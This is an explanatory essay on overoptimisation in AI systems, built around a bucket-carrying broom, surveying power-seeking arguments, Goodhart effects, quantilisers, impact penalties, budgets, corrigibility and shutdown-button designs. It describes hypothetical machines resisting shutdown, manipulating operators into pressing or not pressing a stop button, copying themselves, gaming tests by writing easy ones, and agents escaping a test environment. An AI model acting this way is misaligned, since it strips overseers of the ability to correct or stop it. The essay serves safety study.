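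If a flood is ten times as bad as a full cauldron is good, the sixth extra bucket is a good idea only if it raises the chance of a flood by less than one in 64,000. The flat penalty of 0.0001 doesn't reflect this risk, because it is the same whether the bucket lands in the cauldron or on the floor.

The charge also applies only to buckets. Suppose the workshop has a sluice gate that lets in the river, and opening it would cut the doubt to one in a million. Pouring six buckets gives the broom 0.99924 after charges, while opening the gate uses no buckets and gives it 0.999999, so the broom opens the gate and floods the building. The owner could add a charge for opening the gate, but the broom might then find a hose, or enchant a second broom whose buckets nobody counts. The charge works only if it covers everything the owner cares about, and the owner avoided listing all of that by writing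 a short order. An impact penalty is meant to remove the need for such a list by charging for any change to the world beyond what the task requires.

### An acceptable plan can still be a bad one

A satisficing broom with a threshold of 95% may stop at once, because the chance that the cauldron is full is already 99%. But the threshold doesn't rule out a flood, so the broom may instead open the sluice gate, or build a maximiser and give it the job. The result depends on which acceptable plan the broom happens to consider first. Arbital adds that the rule doesn't forbid anything after one o'clock, so the broom could then destroy the world without lowering its score.

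How much the broom must do also depends on the threshold. At 99.999%, it needs ten extra buckets. If the cauldron has a slow leak, ordinary pouring may never reach that figure, and only drastic plans would be acceptable. An owner can avoid this by setting the threshold well below what an ordinary plan achieves, but a 95% threshold allows up to one failure in twenty. A quantiliser, which picks at random among the best fraction of ordinary plans, is one proposal for making drastic choices rare.

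### Why different goals lead to the same steps

A maximiser can also raise its chance of success by protecting itself or getting more equipment. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2016) later explained in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that the robot would protect itself because it can't play chess when it is turned off.

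His restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), explains the other steps. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. Copies of itself in different places would protect it against the loss of any one, but the robot would still protect itself because it can be surer of its own commitment to chess than of theirs. Gans later used a similar doubt to argue that a paperclip machine might not build powerful helpers.

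Limited goals can favour these steps too. Soares borrows an example from Stuart Russell about a robot that goes to the supermarket for milk. If one route is much safer, the robot takes it, because it can't deliver the milk if it is destroyed. Yudkowsky explains the extra brooms in *Fantasia* the same way, without assuming that brooms want to reproduce. Suppose a broom has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down before the job is done. If a spare has the same independent risk, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The spare adds about 0.001 to expected utility, more than the fourth extra bucket does.

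A machine with a limited job has less incentive to stay on as the job nears completion. After six extra buckets, switching the broom off lowers its expected utility by at most 0.00016, so even a small penalty for resisting would outweigh the gain. A factory that earns a point for every paperclip loses the points from all its future production whenever somebody shuts it down. A limited goal is therefore safer in this respect, but a maximiser that faces no penalty for resisting shutdown will still resist for even the smallest gain.

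### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Critics have put such arguments down to people imagining human instincts in machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to clarify the dispute with a proof that assumes no instincts. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves among a fixed set of states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. They define a state's power as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions:

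Power of *s* = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward from *s* − reward at *s*)

The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The formula subtracts the reward at *s* because the agent is already there and can't change it.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state with no exit has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. More options raise power because the agent can pick whichever turns out best.

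Turner and colleagues define precisely what it means for "most" reward functions to favour keeping options open. They shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way and count how often each action is optimal. Suppose a far-sighted agent can end up permanently in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible arrangements, so the agent avoids it in the other four. If there were a thousand alternatives, shutdown would have the highest reward in only one arrangement in 1,001. In the video game *Pac-Man*, dying leads to a single "game over" state while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open, so a far-sighted optimal player avoids the ghosts under most reward functions, including ones unlike the game's own score.

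The proof covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent fully observes. These worlds must also have a symmetry in which the options after one choice include a relabelled copy of the options after the other. Turner and colleagues expected the conclusions to extend further, but noted that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex settings. They only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

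Another limit of counting arrangements is that designers don't choose rewards at random. A designer could give the full reward to a broom that is switched off beside a full cauldron, and the theorem allows such exceptions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

Turner later became much more critical of this work. In May 2023, he added a note to his forum post on the result, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it was badly unrealistic about what reward does in training. He also pointed to follow-up work that no longer assumed optimal policies and treated rewards more realistically.

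An agent also won't necessarily do everything that would help it achieve its goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In the cauldron example, these scruples would work like penalties for harming the other things the owner cares about. He adds that an agent might seek some power, but not nearly enough to take control of humanity.

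Thorstad also challenges the counting of states with an imaginary "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that replaces the single shutdown state. An agent in Dreamland only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could easily make agents harmless. If that seems absurd because the sheep-counting states are all really alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. This is a good objection to predicting behaviour from the theorem alone. However, Thorstad's main target is the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity, and a machine would need far less power to cause a smaller harm such as flooding a workshop.

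### When a better score means a worse result

A maximiser can also do harm because its score is only a stand-in for what the owner wants. Goodhart's law, from economics, is that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once somebody pushes it hard as a target. If the broom's score were the total volume of water in the workshop, the first twenty buckets would raise it by filling the cauldron. Any more buckets would still raise the score, but the water would spill onto the floor.

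*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies this to the training of general-purpose AI. Developers can't write down everything they want as a formula, so they train a model on an imperfect substitute. The model doesn't fully satisfy even the substitute, because its capacity and training data are limited and training ends before finding the best possible settings.

The harm this causes depends on how hard the developers optimise and on the kind of errors in the score. Maier and colleagues treat the score as the true value plus an error and consider what happens as training selects ever higher scores. The highest scorers really are good if the true value varies more at the extremes than the error does. If the error has the more extreme values, it increasingly determines which models score highest, and further optimisation becomes useless or, in what they call the strong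 Goodhart regime, lowers the true value.

The best rated of ten restaurants is probably good, but the best rated of a million may be the one that bought the most fake reviews. If it paid for them by buying cheaper ingredients, choosing by rating is worse than choosing at random. Similarly, in the racing game *CoastRunners*, an AI agent learned to circle endlessly, collecting checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race.

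To find the point where more optimisation starts to do harm, developers would need to know how the errors behave at the extremes. That would require a precise account of what they really want, which they don't have. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should set a limit in advance, for example by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

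This is a good reason for caution, but developers can't use it to decide where to put the limit. If they can't locate the harmful point beforehand, they can't show that a particular margin is wide enough. Maier and colleagues call the strong regime a plausible default, yet the mathematical results they rely on cover only certain families of probability distributions. An owner who sees the floor getting wet can stop the machine, and a stock count would similarly have helped the owner of Wiener's bottle factory. The case for setting a limit in advance is much stronger when the harm is hidden or irreversible. Maier and colleagues expect the harm to be irreversible because they think highly optimised agents will resist correction, so this part of their argument depends on instrumental convergence.

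Their limit also applies to training, not to the work a system does afterwards. A broom whose training stopped early could still pour too much water if it used expected utility to decide whether to pour each bucket and there was no penalty for pouring.

### Systems that are not maximisers

The main objection to the cauldron argument is that trained AI systems don't maximise their reward or any other fixed utility. In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that adjusts the system during training, and it needn't become the system's goal. Turner saw that his own earlier work had mistaken reward for the goal. The errors Maier and colleagues describe also mean a trained model falls short of its objective, and Thorstad doubts that artificial agents are well described as optimising fixed goals.

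Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, an idea from one of Russell's examples. It refused on the grounds that its purpose would be to reduce suffering, so speed was evidently not the only thing that mattered in its answer. However, the question drew attention to the harm, as did the one that led Gemini to reject the paperclip answers.

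Yudkowsky defends the utility model on the grounds that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose could spend a fortune on taxis going in circles. He argues that sufficiently advanced agents will avoid such mistakes and so behave as if they had a consistent utility function. But a broom that stops after six buckets is also consistent, and so is one that fetches none because it values a dry floor. Unlimited effort comes from a utility function that places no value on saving effort, and an agent can be consistent without having that kind of utility function.

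The argument also applies to imperfect maximisers. Soares's broom has time to examine only some of its possible actions and picks one that scores relatively well. A broom that can't detect gains smaller than 0.001 would stop after three extra buckets. But it would stop only because its precision is poor, and a more capable version might keep going.

Systems can also overdo a job without maximising anything. Thorstad describes an agent whose developers trained it to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys too, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. It wasn't maximising its reward, which came from opening chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then kept chopping as fast as it could in new surroundings until it had cut down the forest. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that broader training makes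 such errors less likely. This is plausible for keys and chests, which any current language model can explain, but less reassuring about knowing when to stop if the training seldom included jobs where more work made things worse.

A developer can also create the problem in the code that runs the model. A program written to restart an agent until a test passes will do so regardless of the model's own goal. If a bug makes the test impossible to pass, the program will keep restarting the agent until it exhausts a budget or somebody stops it.

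## Proposals for limiting effort and side effects

A budget would stop a program that keeps restarting an agent, but only after the program had spent all of it. Researchers have proposed limits that take effect sooner. Some change the task a system is given or how it chooses among plans, and others change what counts towards its score. Most of these ideas are older than today's language-model agents, so much of the evidence comes from proofs and small simulations.

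### Small jobs and questions to the user

In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of a machine asked to paint all cars pink. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the range of problems people can.) The job has an end, but a machine might keep building new cars to paint, or paint everything in sight in case some of it is a car. It might also paint the cars white and shine pink lights on them, because white paint is cheaper.

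*Task AGI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes a machine for requests like this. It takes one bounded task at a time from people and can ask questions before and during the work, such as whether toy cars count. But it won't ask if it fails to notice the ambiguity and is confident in a wrong interpretation.

A machine with modest jobs can also have modest abilities, since painting cars doesn't require the power to redesign an economy. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky warns that such limits are harder to set than they look. Designers would have to remove the incentive to gain resources and abilities throughout the system. A machine can also often work out a specialised skill from general ones, so a painting robot without any chemistry training might still learn to make paint if it can read a textbook. Yudkowsky would rather build a machine that never searches for a way around its limits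 than rely on that search failing.

*Task AGI* suggests that this approach might reduce the problem of building a safe system from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One drawback is that users are continually tempted to misuse a powerful machine that takes orders. Because the approach is a set of requirements rather than an algorithm, researchers can test parts of it but not the whole. Coding agents that accept one job and stop to ask questions meet some of the requirements, though a single job can still run for many hours.

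Giving a machine a limited task doesn't help much if the machine maximises, as in the cauldron example. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues use the term "mild optimisation" in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for pursuing a goal without trying too hard. Game developers do something similar when they limit how many moves ahead a computer opponent can search.

### Picking at random from the better plans

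A quantiliser is a more precise attempt at mild optimisation. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, proposed it as an alternative to maximising. A designer starts with a *base distribution*, which gives each possible plan a probability, such as how often a person would choose it. The quantiliser ranks the plans by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their combined base probability reaches a fraction *q*. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

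Suppose people have 1,000 equally common ways of filling a cauldron. One of them, opening the sluice gate, floods the building, but it ranks first because it is the most certain to fill the cauldron. A maximiser opens the gate every time. With *q* = 0.1, a quantiliser picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it opens the gate 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for people.

This increase has an upper limit. If *D*(*a*) is the base probability of plan *a*, the quantiliser chooses *a* with a probability *Q*(*a*) that satisfies

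*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

because the plans it keeps had a total probability of *q*, and dividing by *q* makes that total 1. Plans outside the best fraction get a probability of zero. (If plans tie at the cut-off, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.) Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm a plan does, which is never below zero. Multiplying by the harm and adding up all the plans gives

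expected harm = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*)/*q* = (expected harm of the base distribution)/*q*

If a flood counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm is 0.001 under the base distribution and at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 under the quantiliser. The cauldron example reaches this maximum because its only harmful plan is among the best tenth. If that plan were among the worst 900, the quantiliser would never choose it.

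The designer doesn't need to know which plans are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. Lowering *q* usually improves the result but weakens the protection. At *q* = 0.01, the expected harm could be 100 times that of the base distribution. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better.

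### When the guarantee holds

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines plans whose real value can be higher or lower than their score. The quantiliser has the best guarantee if plans can be much worse than they look but not much better. If they can also be much better, the guarantee disappears. The base distribution may contain unexpectedly good plans that offset the unexpectedly bad ones, and choosing the best-scoring tenth could discard the good plans and keep the bad ones. In that case, only copying the base distribution exactly has a guarantee.

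Carey tested the method in three simulated environments, using recordings of people as the base distribution. In each, the score differed from what the designer wanted:

- A car had to reach a finish line, but its score rewarded moving to the right, so the maximising agent parked on the right-hand hill.
- A hopping robot had to move forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward, so the agent fell over.
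- A pinball player earned ordinary points, but the designer didn't want it to trap the ball between two bumpers. The agent trapped the ball there.

The quantilisers did better than the maximising agents in all three tasks. But in the car and pinball tasks, they did somewhat worse than a program that just imitated the recordings. They clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at *q* = 0.01. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, because trapping the ball could only reduce the true score. But the quantilisers had learned from a few hundred recorded games rather than the true base distribution, and learning added errors that the proof doesn't cover.

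*When to use quantilization* adds the condition that doing a little better than a person has to be enough. If better plans are too rare in the base distribution, imitation is the safer choice. The method is therefore better suited to ordinary jobs such as filling a cauldron than to curing a disease nobody has cured.

### Where the ordinary plans come from

Taylor and colleagues consider the base distribution the main difficulty. Picking from it at random has to be safe, yet its best 1% has to be good enough to do the job. If people solve a hard problem in one attempt out of a million, *q* has to be about a millionth for the quantiliser to solve it reliably, and the bound on harm is then about a million times the harm from the base distribution.

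*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a language model trained on human writing as the source of plans. The simplest method is to sample many plans and keep the one with the best score. Finding a one-in-1,000 plan this way takes about 1,000 samples, which requires a lot of computation, and the unusual plans may include ones that no decent person would have proposed. A commenter replied that a quantiliser is meant to be safer than a system that optimises without such a model, not safer than the model it samples from.

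Developers already use this kind of selection, called *best-of-N sampling*. A language model writes *N* answers, a second model scores them, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. The program can return an answer only if it is among the *N* samples, so the chance of returning it is at most *N* times its chance of appearing in a single sample. This is the same sort of bound that a quantiliser with *q* = 1/*N* gives, and it likewise weakens as *N* grows.

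In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-N gets worse beyond a certain *N* when the scores contain errors. In their experiments on a set of maths problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell as *N* increased, while the scores kept rising. They designed a method that limits how far selection can favour unusual answers, and its accuracy didn't fall as they added samples. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that are unlike the model's typical ones. Both papers test ways of choosing an answer, which is much simpler than deciding when to stop a long job.

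A learned base distribution may also be unsafe in ways its source wasn't. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues studied a related precaution used to train language models. Developers reward a model for good answers but penalize it for moving too far from an earlier version that only predicts text. The penalty depends on the KL divergence, which measures how easily an observer could tell from the model's choices that the earlier version hadn't made them.

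The proof concerns an ideal learner that imitates trustworthy people. In a situation it has never seen, the learner can't determine what those people would do, so it has to assign some probability to behaviour they would never choose. It assigns more of this probability to simple behaviour, and "get as much reward as possible" is a simple rule. An agent could therefore behave normally until something unprecedented happens, then start maximising reward with little extra penalty. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

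Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by training a language model, Mixtral, with this penalty. The trained system exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment doesn't confirm that maximising would be simple enough in practice for the whole argument to apply. Cohen and colleagues suggest using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but the version with a proof takes too much computing to run.

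### Many choices in a row

The quantiliser's bound applies to a single choice, so the risk can add up over repeated choices. If a broom fills a cauldron once a day with a 1% chance of a flood each time, the chance of at least one flood in 100 days is about 63%. If people do the same job with a 0.1% chance of a flood each time, it is about 10%.

The bound weakens faster when a disaster takes several steps. Suppose it requires three unusual choices in a row, and a person makes each one once in 1,000 times. A person would then make all three once in a billion attempts. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 could make each choice ten times as often, and so all three once in a million attempts, which is 1,000 times the human rate. With 20 such choices, the multiplier is 10²⁰, which makes the bound useless.

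Choosing a complete plan at the start would count as one choice, but the plan would need to cover everything that might happen. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming that costs are independent, and shows that computing the resulting policy isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. These results cover only small formal models.

A quantiliser can also hand its work to a maximiser, though at most 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. This limit is reassuring if people rarely delegate in this way, but engineers routinely write optimising programs. *Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its own method in the systems it builds.

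### Charging for changes to the world

An impact penalty limits what a plan does to its surroundings, whether or not the plan is unusual. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a machine that builds a house for a homeless family. The machine shouldn't tear down the neighbours' houses for materials, but it should let the new house improve the family's life. A penalty on every large effect would discourage both the demolition and the improvement.

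One early proposal compares the predicted future with the future if the machine does nothing, and penalizes the machine for the difference. A machine building a house for a family could then reduce its penalty by finishing the house and keeping the family out. Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting effects that follow from completing the task, such as the family moving in. This would also exempt unwanted consequences, such as the house collapsing on the family because of a bad design.

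Turner, who worked on the theorem about power-seeking, also developed a penalty called *attainable utility preservation*. It charges an agent for changing how well it could achieve other goals:

score(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*n*) × Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

Here *R* is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Each *Qᵢ* is the most the agent could expect to achieve on one of *n* other goals after that action. The number λ sets how heavily changes in the *Qᵢ* are penalized. The vertical bars make gains count as well as losses, so the penalty also discourages an agent from gaining power it doesn't need.

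Suppose a broom gets 1 point for opening the sluice gate and 0.9 for pouring a bucket, and its other goals are sweeping the floor and lighting the fire. Opening the gate would cause a flood, reducing how well the broom could sweep from 0.8 to 0.1 and how well it could light the fire from 0.6 to 0.2, an average change of 0.55. With λ = 1, opening the gate scores 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. If pouring a bucket changes each of these abilities by only 0.02, pouring scores 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88, so the broom pours the bucket without having to be told that floods are bad.

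Turner and his colleagues first tested the method in small grid worlds, on tasks such as getting past a box without pushing it into a corner where it would stay stuck. They later used SafeLife, a more complicated grid world based on Conway's Game of Life. A penalty based on a single randomly generated goal let the agent complete its task there while avoiding many side effects. These results show that the other goals needn't be a list of human values, at least in worlds made of a few kinds of objects.

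It is difficult to choose the *baseline*, the situation against which the agent's effects are measured. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway, such as rain filling a barrel. If it is the world as it would have been without the agent, undoing the benefits of the task lowers the penalty. A machine that cured a patient might then let him die because he would have died without it. The formula above avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But once the gate is open, closing it counts as a change, so the agent may have a reason to leave it open.

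Another weakness is that the formula measures what the agent itself could achieve, so it may miss power that the agent gives to a separate machine. A broom could build a second broom that floods the workshop while keeping the first broom's own options about the same. Penalizing the agent for everything a helper does would require a reliable way to tell which machines are helpers.

An impact penalty also doesn't limit an agent's effort. Taylor and colleagues describe a machine that uses every resource it has to keep bystanders from noticing its work, because their reactions would count as an impact.

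### Caring only about the present job

An agent has less reason to gain power if it can't use that power before its rewards end. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design based on this idea. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave, and the agent chooses actions only for the reward in that episode.

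Anything the operator does outside the room happens too late to affect the agent's reward, so the agent would gain nothing by persuading him to copy it onto other computers, even if it knew exactly how to do so. The argument depends on the room, because an agent with an internet connection could affect the world during the episode and use the results to increase its reward.

The proof that the agent is useful assumes that its set of possible world-models includes the true one. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, less often over time, and the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The safety proof also assumes that an accurate model in which reward depends on events outside the room needs more memory than one limited to the room. The design favours models that use little memory because the agent might otherwise adopt one in which outside events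 affect its reward.

The safety result holds only in the limit, after the agent has learned enough, so it doesn't rule out dangerous behaviour early on. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run, because the agent has to consider an enormous number of models of the whole world. The agent is still a maximiser within each episode, so a short horizon wouldn't stop it from flooding a room that contained a cauldron and a tap.

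*MONA* (2025), from researchers at Google DeepMind, applies a related idea to systems that developers can train. The method rewards each step for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer thinks it is, but not for what happens later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it could earn more reward by writing easy tests. MONA removed that incentive because the program's later success didn't increase the reward for writing the tests.

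MONA relies on the overseer's judgement. A good first step that looks pointless to the overseer gets little reward, so the model may never learn a strategy that people don't already understand. The overseer may also approve a harmful step. MONA changes what training rewards, but a model trained this way can still work for a long time if each new step looks worthwhile.

### When too much counts as failure

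A designer can also write the upper limit into the goal. A broom might score 1 if the cauldron is between 90% and 100% full and 0 otherwise. Unlike the satisficer's threshold, which permits a flood, this range makes overfilling a failure. In a smoother version, the score is minus the square of the distance from a target level. With a target of 95 litres, 97 litres scores −4 and 105 litres scores −100, so the penalty grows faster than the error.

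Diminishing returns help when a machine has several things to look after. If the score for each of two cauldrons is the square root of the number of buckets in it, putting all 100 buckets in one scores 10, and putting 50 in each scores about 14.1. With one point per bucket, both choices would score 100, so the broom could ignore one cauldron. But the hundredth bucket in a cauldron still adds about 0.05, so diminishing returns alone give the broom no reason to stop if fetching water carries no penalty.

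A comment on *When to use quantilization* discusses a similar change to teachers' pay. If pay rises with every mark their pupils gain, all teachers have a reason to teach to the test. With a fixed bonus for getting pupils' marks past a threshold, good teachers can be fairly confident of earning it by teaching properly, but weak teachers still have a reason to teach to the test. Capping the reward therefore helps most when honest work is enough to earn it.

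A target range limits only the quantity it applies to. The cauldron can be 95% full while the floor is flooded. A range also doesn't solve the problem in Bostrom's example of a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips, which may keep checking its count after it stops producing. Designers would need to penalize checking or have the machine accept a measurement as final. Researchers have begun to test language models on goals with target ranges.

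### Budgets for time, money and permissions

A budget limits what a machine can use to pursue its goal, without changing the goal. An owner might give a coding agent two hours, $50 and access to one folder. When the time or money runs out, a separate program stops the agent, so the limit doesn't depend on the agent deciding that it has done enough. A maximiser would still try to use all of this budget, but it couldn't exceed it.

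Budgets are easy to understand and to combine with the other proposals, and they also work for systems that aren't maximisers. But they stop some jobs just before they are finished, and a few jobs are worse half done than not started. An agent moving a company's records to a new database, for example, could leave them divided between two systems.

The money and time an agent uses are poor measures of the damage it does. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking may have done so with a single request. Permissions would have protected the stranger better, if the booking system had enforced them. An agent that can read a calendar but not change it is safer than one that can change anything for five minutes. Permissions also restrict useful work, and people may stop approving every request by hand, as many experienced users of Claude Code have.

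A budget also has to cover the whole system. If an agent with $50 can start ten helpers with $50 each, the real limit is $550, or more if the helpers can start others. The limit fails if the agent can get around it, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of their test environment.

| Proposal | What it limits | Cost in usefulness | Tried on language-model agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
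| Task-directed AI | The scope of each job | Users have to divide up the work and answer questions | In part, through coding agents that take single jobs and ask questions |
| Quantiliser | How much more often the system picks a plan than the base distribution does | Weaker results and many samples | Mainly related methods, such as best-of-N for single answers |
| Impact penalty | Changes to what the agent could achieve | May prevent large effects that people want | The main tests used small simulated worlds |
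| Short horizon | Rewards from later events | Harder to learn long strategies | MONA in small tasks; the sealed-room agent is too demanding to run |
| Target range | The quantity produced | No credit for useful extra output | In early tests |
| Budget | Time, money and access | Some jobs remain unfinished | Yes, in ordinary use |

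## Proposals for machines that accept being stopped

A budget stops a machine at a point chosen in advance. Goethe's apprentice needed to stop his broom at a moment he hadn't planned for, and a stop button would have let him do that if the broom didn't interfere with it. Engineers know how to fit a button, but a maximiser's score usually depends on whether anyone presses it, so the machine has an incentive to influence the person who decides.

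Soares imagines Mickey rewriting the broom's score so that it rewards a full cauldron until somebody presses the button, and rewards halting after that. Suppose the broom's expected score is 0.99 if it keeps working, and Mickey sets the reward for halting at 0.5. Pressing the button would lower the expected score by 0.49, so the broom gains by making that less likely. If Mickey sets the reward at 2, pressing the button would raise the expected score by 1.01, so the broom gains by getting somebody to press it.

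*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers maximisers that can give up some utility to change the odds of their shutdown button being pressed. It proves that such a machine has an incentive to prevent the press if it expects more utility from running, and to cause the press if it expects more from being shut down. The paper considers the second case potentially very dangerous, because a machine that can't reach its own button might do deliberate harm to make its programmers press it. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists a proposal to use this incentive by giving an agent the goal of shutting down and making useful work its means of doing so. That would be safe only if useful work were also the easiest means.

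*Corrigibility* is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its operators. Soares, Fallenstein and their colleagues list four requirements for a corrigible system. It must tolerate or help with attempts to change it or turn it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It must repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve these properties in any new system it builds and in later versions of itself.

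Soares and colleagues reject the obvious approach of penalizing the machine for deceiving people or blocking the button. The machine would still gain by misleading people, so it would search for ways to do so that the penalties' wording didn't cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

### Making a press cost nothing

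If the reward for halting were exactly 0.99, the broom would have no reason to prevent or cause a press of the button. But the reward needed to keep it indifferent changes as the work goes on. If the cauldron springs a leak and the chance of filling it falls to 0.6, a reward of 0.99 gives the broom a reason to cause a press.

*Utility indifference*, a technique that Stuart Armstrong developed at Oxford, adjusts the figure automatically. If somebody presses the button, the machine gets its shutdown score plus a top-up:

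top-up = (expected normal score if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown score if somebody presses)

The machine expects the same total score whether or not someone presses the shutdown button, so it won't sacrifice any of its normal score to make a press more or less likely. Once someone presses the button, the machine halts, because the top-up is already fixed and only the shutdown score still depends on what it does.

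A side effect of the method is that, until the button is pressed, the machine plans exactly as if nobody will ever press it. It doesn't tamper with the button, but it has no reason to keep it working. Soares and colleagues describe a machine that writes the control software for heavy equipment on a building site. If making the equipment obey the button takes even slightly more work, the machine won't do it, no matter how heavily its shutdown score penalizes equipment that keeps running.

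The machine can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed at convenient moments. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. If it arranges for the button to be pressed after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the top-up gives the machine 10 for tails as well. Such a machine might take wild gambles and have itself shut down whenever they failed.

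*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder version, which gives a machine whatever reward it expects at the moment it reaches the button. The machine may still do better to avoid the button, because it might expect a larger reward on a route that never passes it. *Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which indifference works. Among other things, the person has to stay vigilant, and the machine and anything it has built must still be able to obey, regardless of what the machine did earlier. Those conditions are plausible for a broom in a workshop with its owner present, but much less so for a network like Dick's.

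Designers could instead order a machine to preserve its off switch above all else. Soares and colleagues point out that it might then use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could shut down if asked. In that case, the safety measure itself would cause the same problem as the locked front door. Designers would also have to define "shut down". A machine halfway through constructing a building could endanger people if it abandoned its controls at once, but dismantling the building first might take days.

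### Interruptions that leave no lesson

A learning machine may come to avoid the stop button without planning to. A system is *interruptible* if people can stop it midway and it neither resists nor learns to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines this property formally and examines which learning methods satisfy it.

Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward *r* just received and the value of the next situation *s*′, which the number γ discounts for being later:

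- Q-learning: *r* + γ × (the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) of any available action *a*′)
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the machine actually takes next

Suppose a broom can fetch water from the river for 10 points or from an indoor tank for 6. On half its river trips, its owner stops it on the bank and it earns nothing. Without discounting, Q-learning assigns a river trip a value of 10, because the best action on the bank is still to fill the bucket. Sarsa averages the actual outcomes, including the interrupted trips, and assigns a value of 5, so the broom learns to use the tank and avoid the place where its owner stops it.

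Sarsa needs one change to avoid this. In its calculations, the modified method replaces the action the owner forced with the one the broom's own policy would have chosen, and the river is worth 10 again. Orseau and Armstrong also show that even an ideal learner that no computer could run can be made safely interruptible in deterministic worlds that a computer could simulate.

Q-learning avoids the distortion only if the interruption works by changing the agent's action. If the owner lets the broom dip its bucket in the river and then tips the water out, the broom learns that dipping often earns nothing, and either method will lower the value it assigns to that action. The training methods that Cullen and colleagues use on language models and on agents in small simulated worlds also learn from what the system actually did, so Q-learning's exemption doesn't automatically extend to them.

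### A machine that gains by asking

A safely interruptible broom ignores that its owner keeps stopping it at the river, although he presumably has a reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a machine that tries to do what a person wants, is uncertain what that is, and treats the person's decision as information about it. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the machine off.

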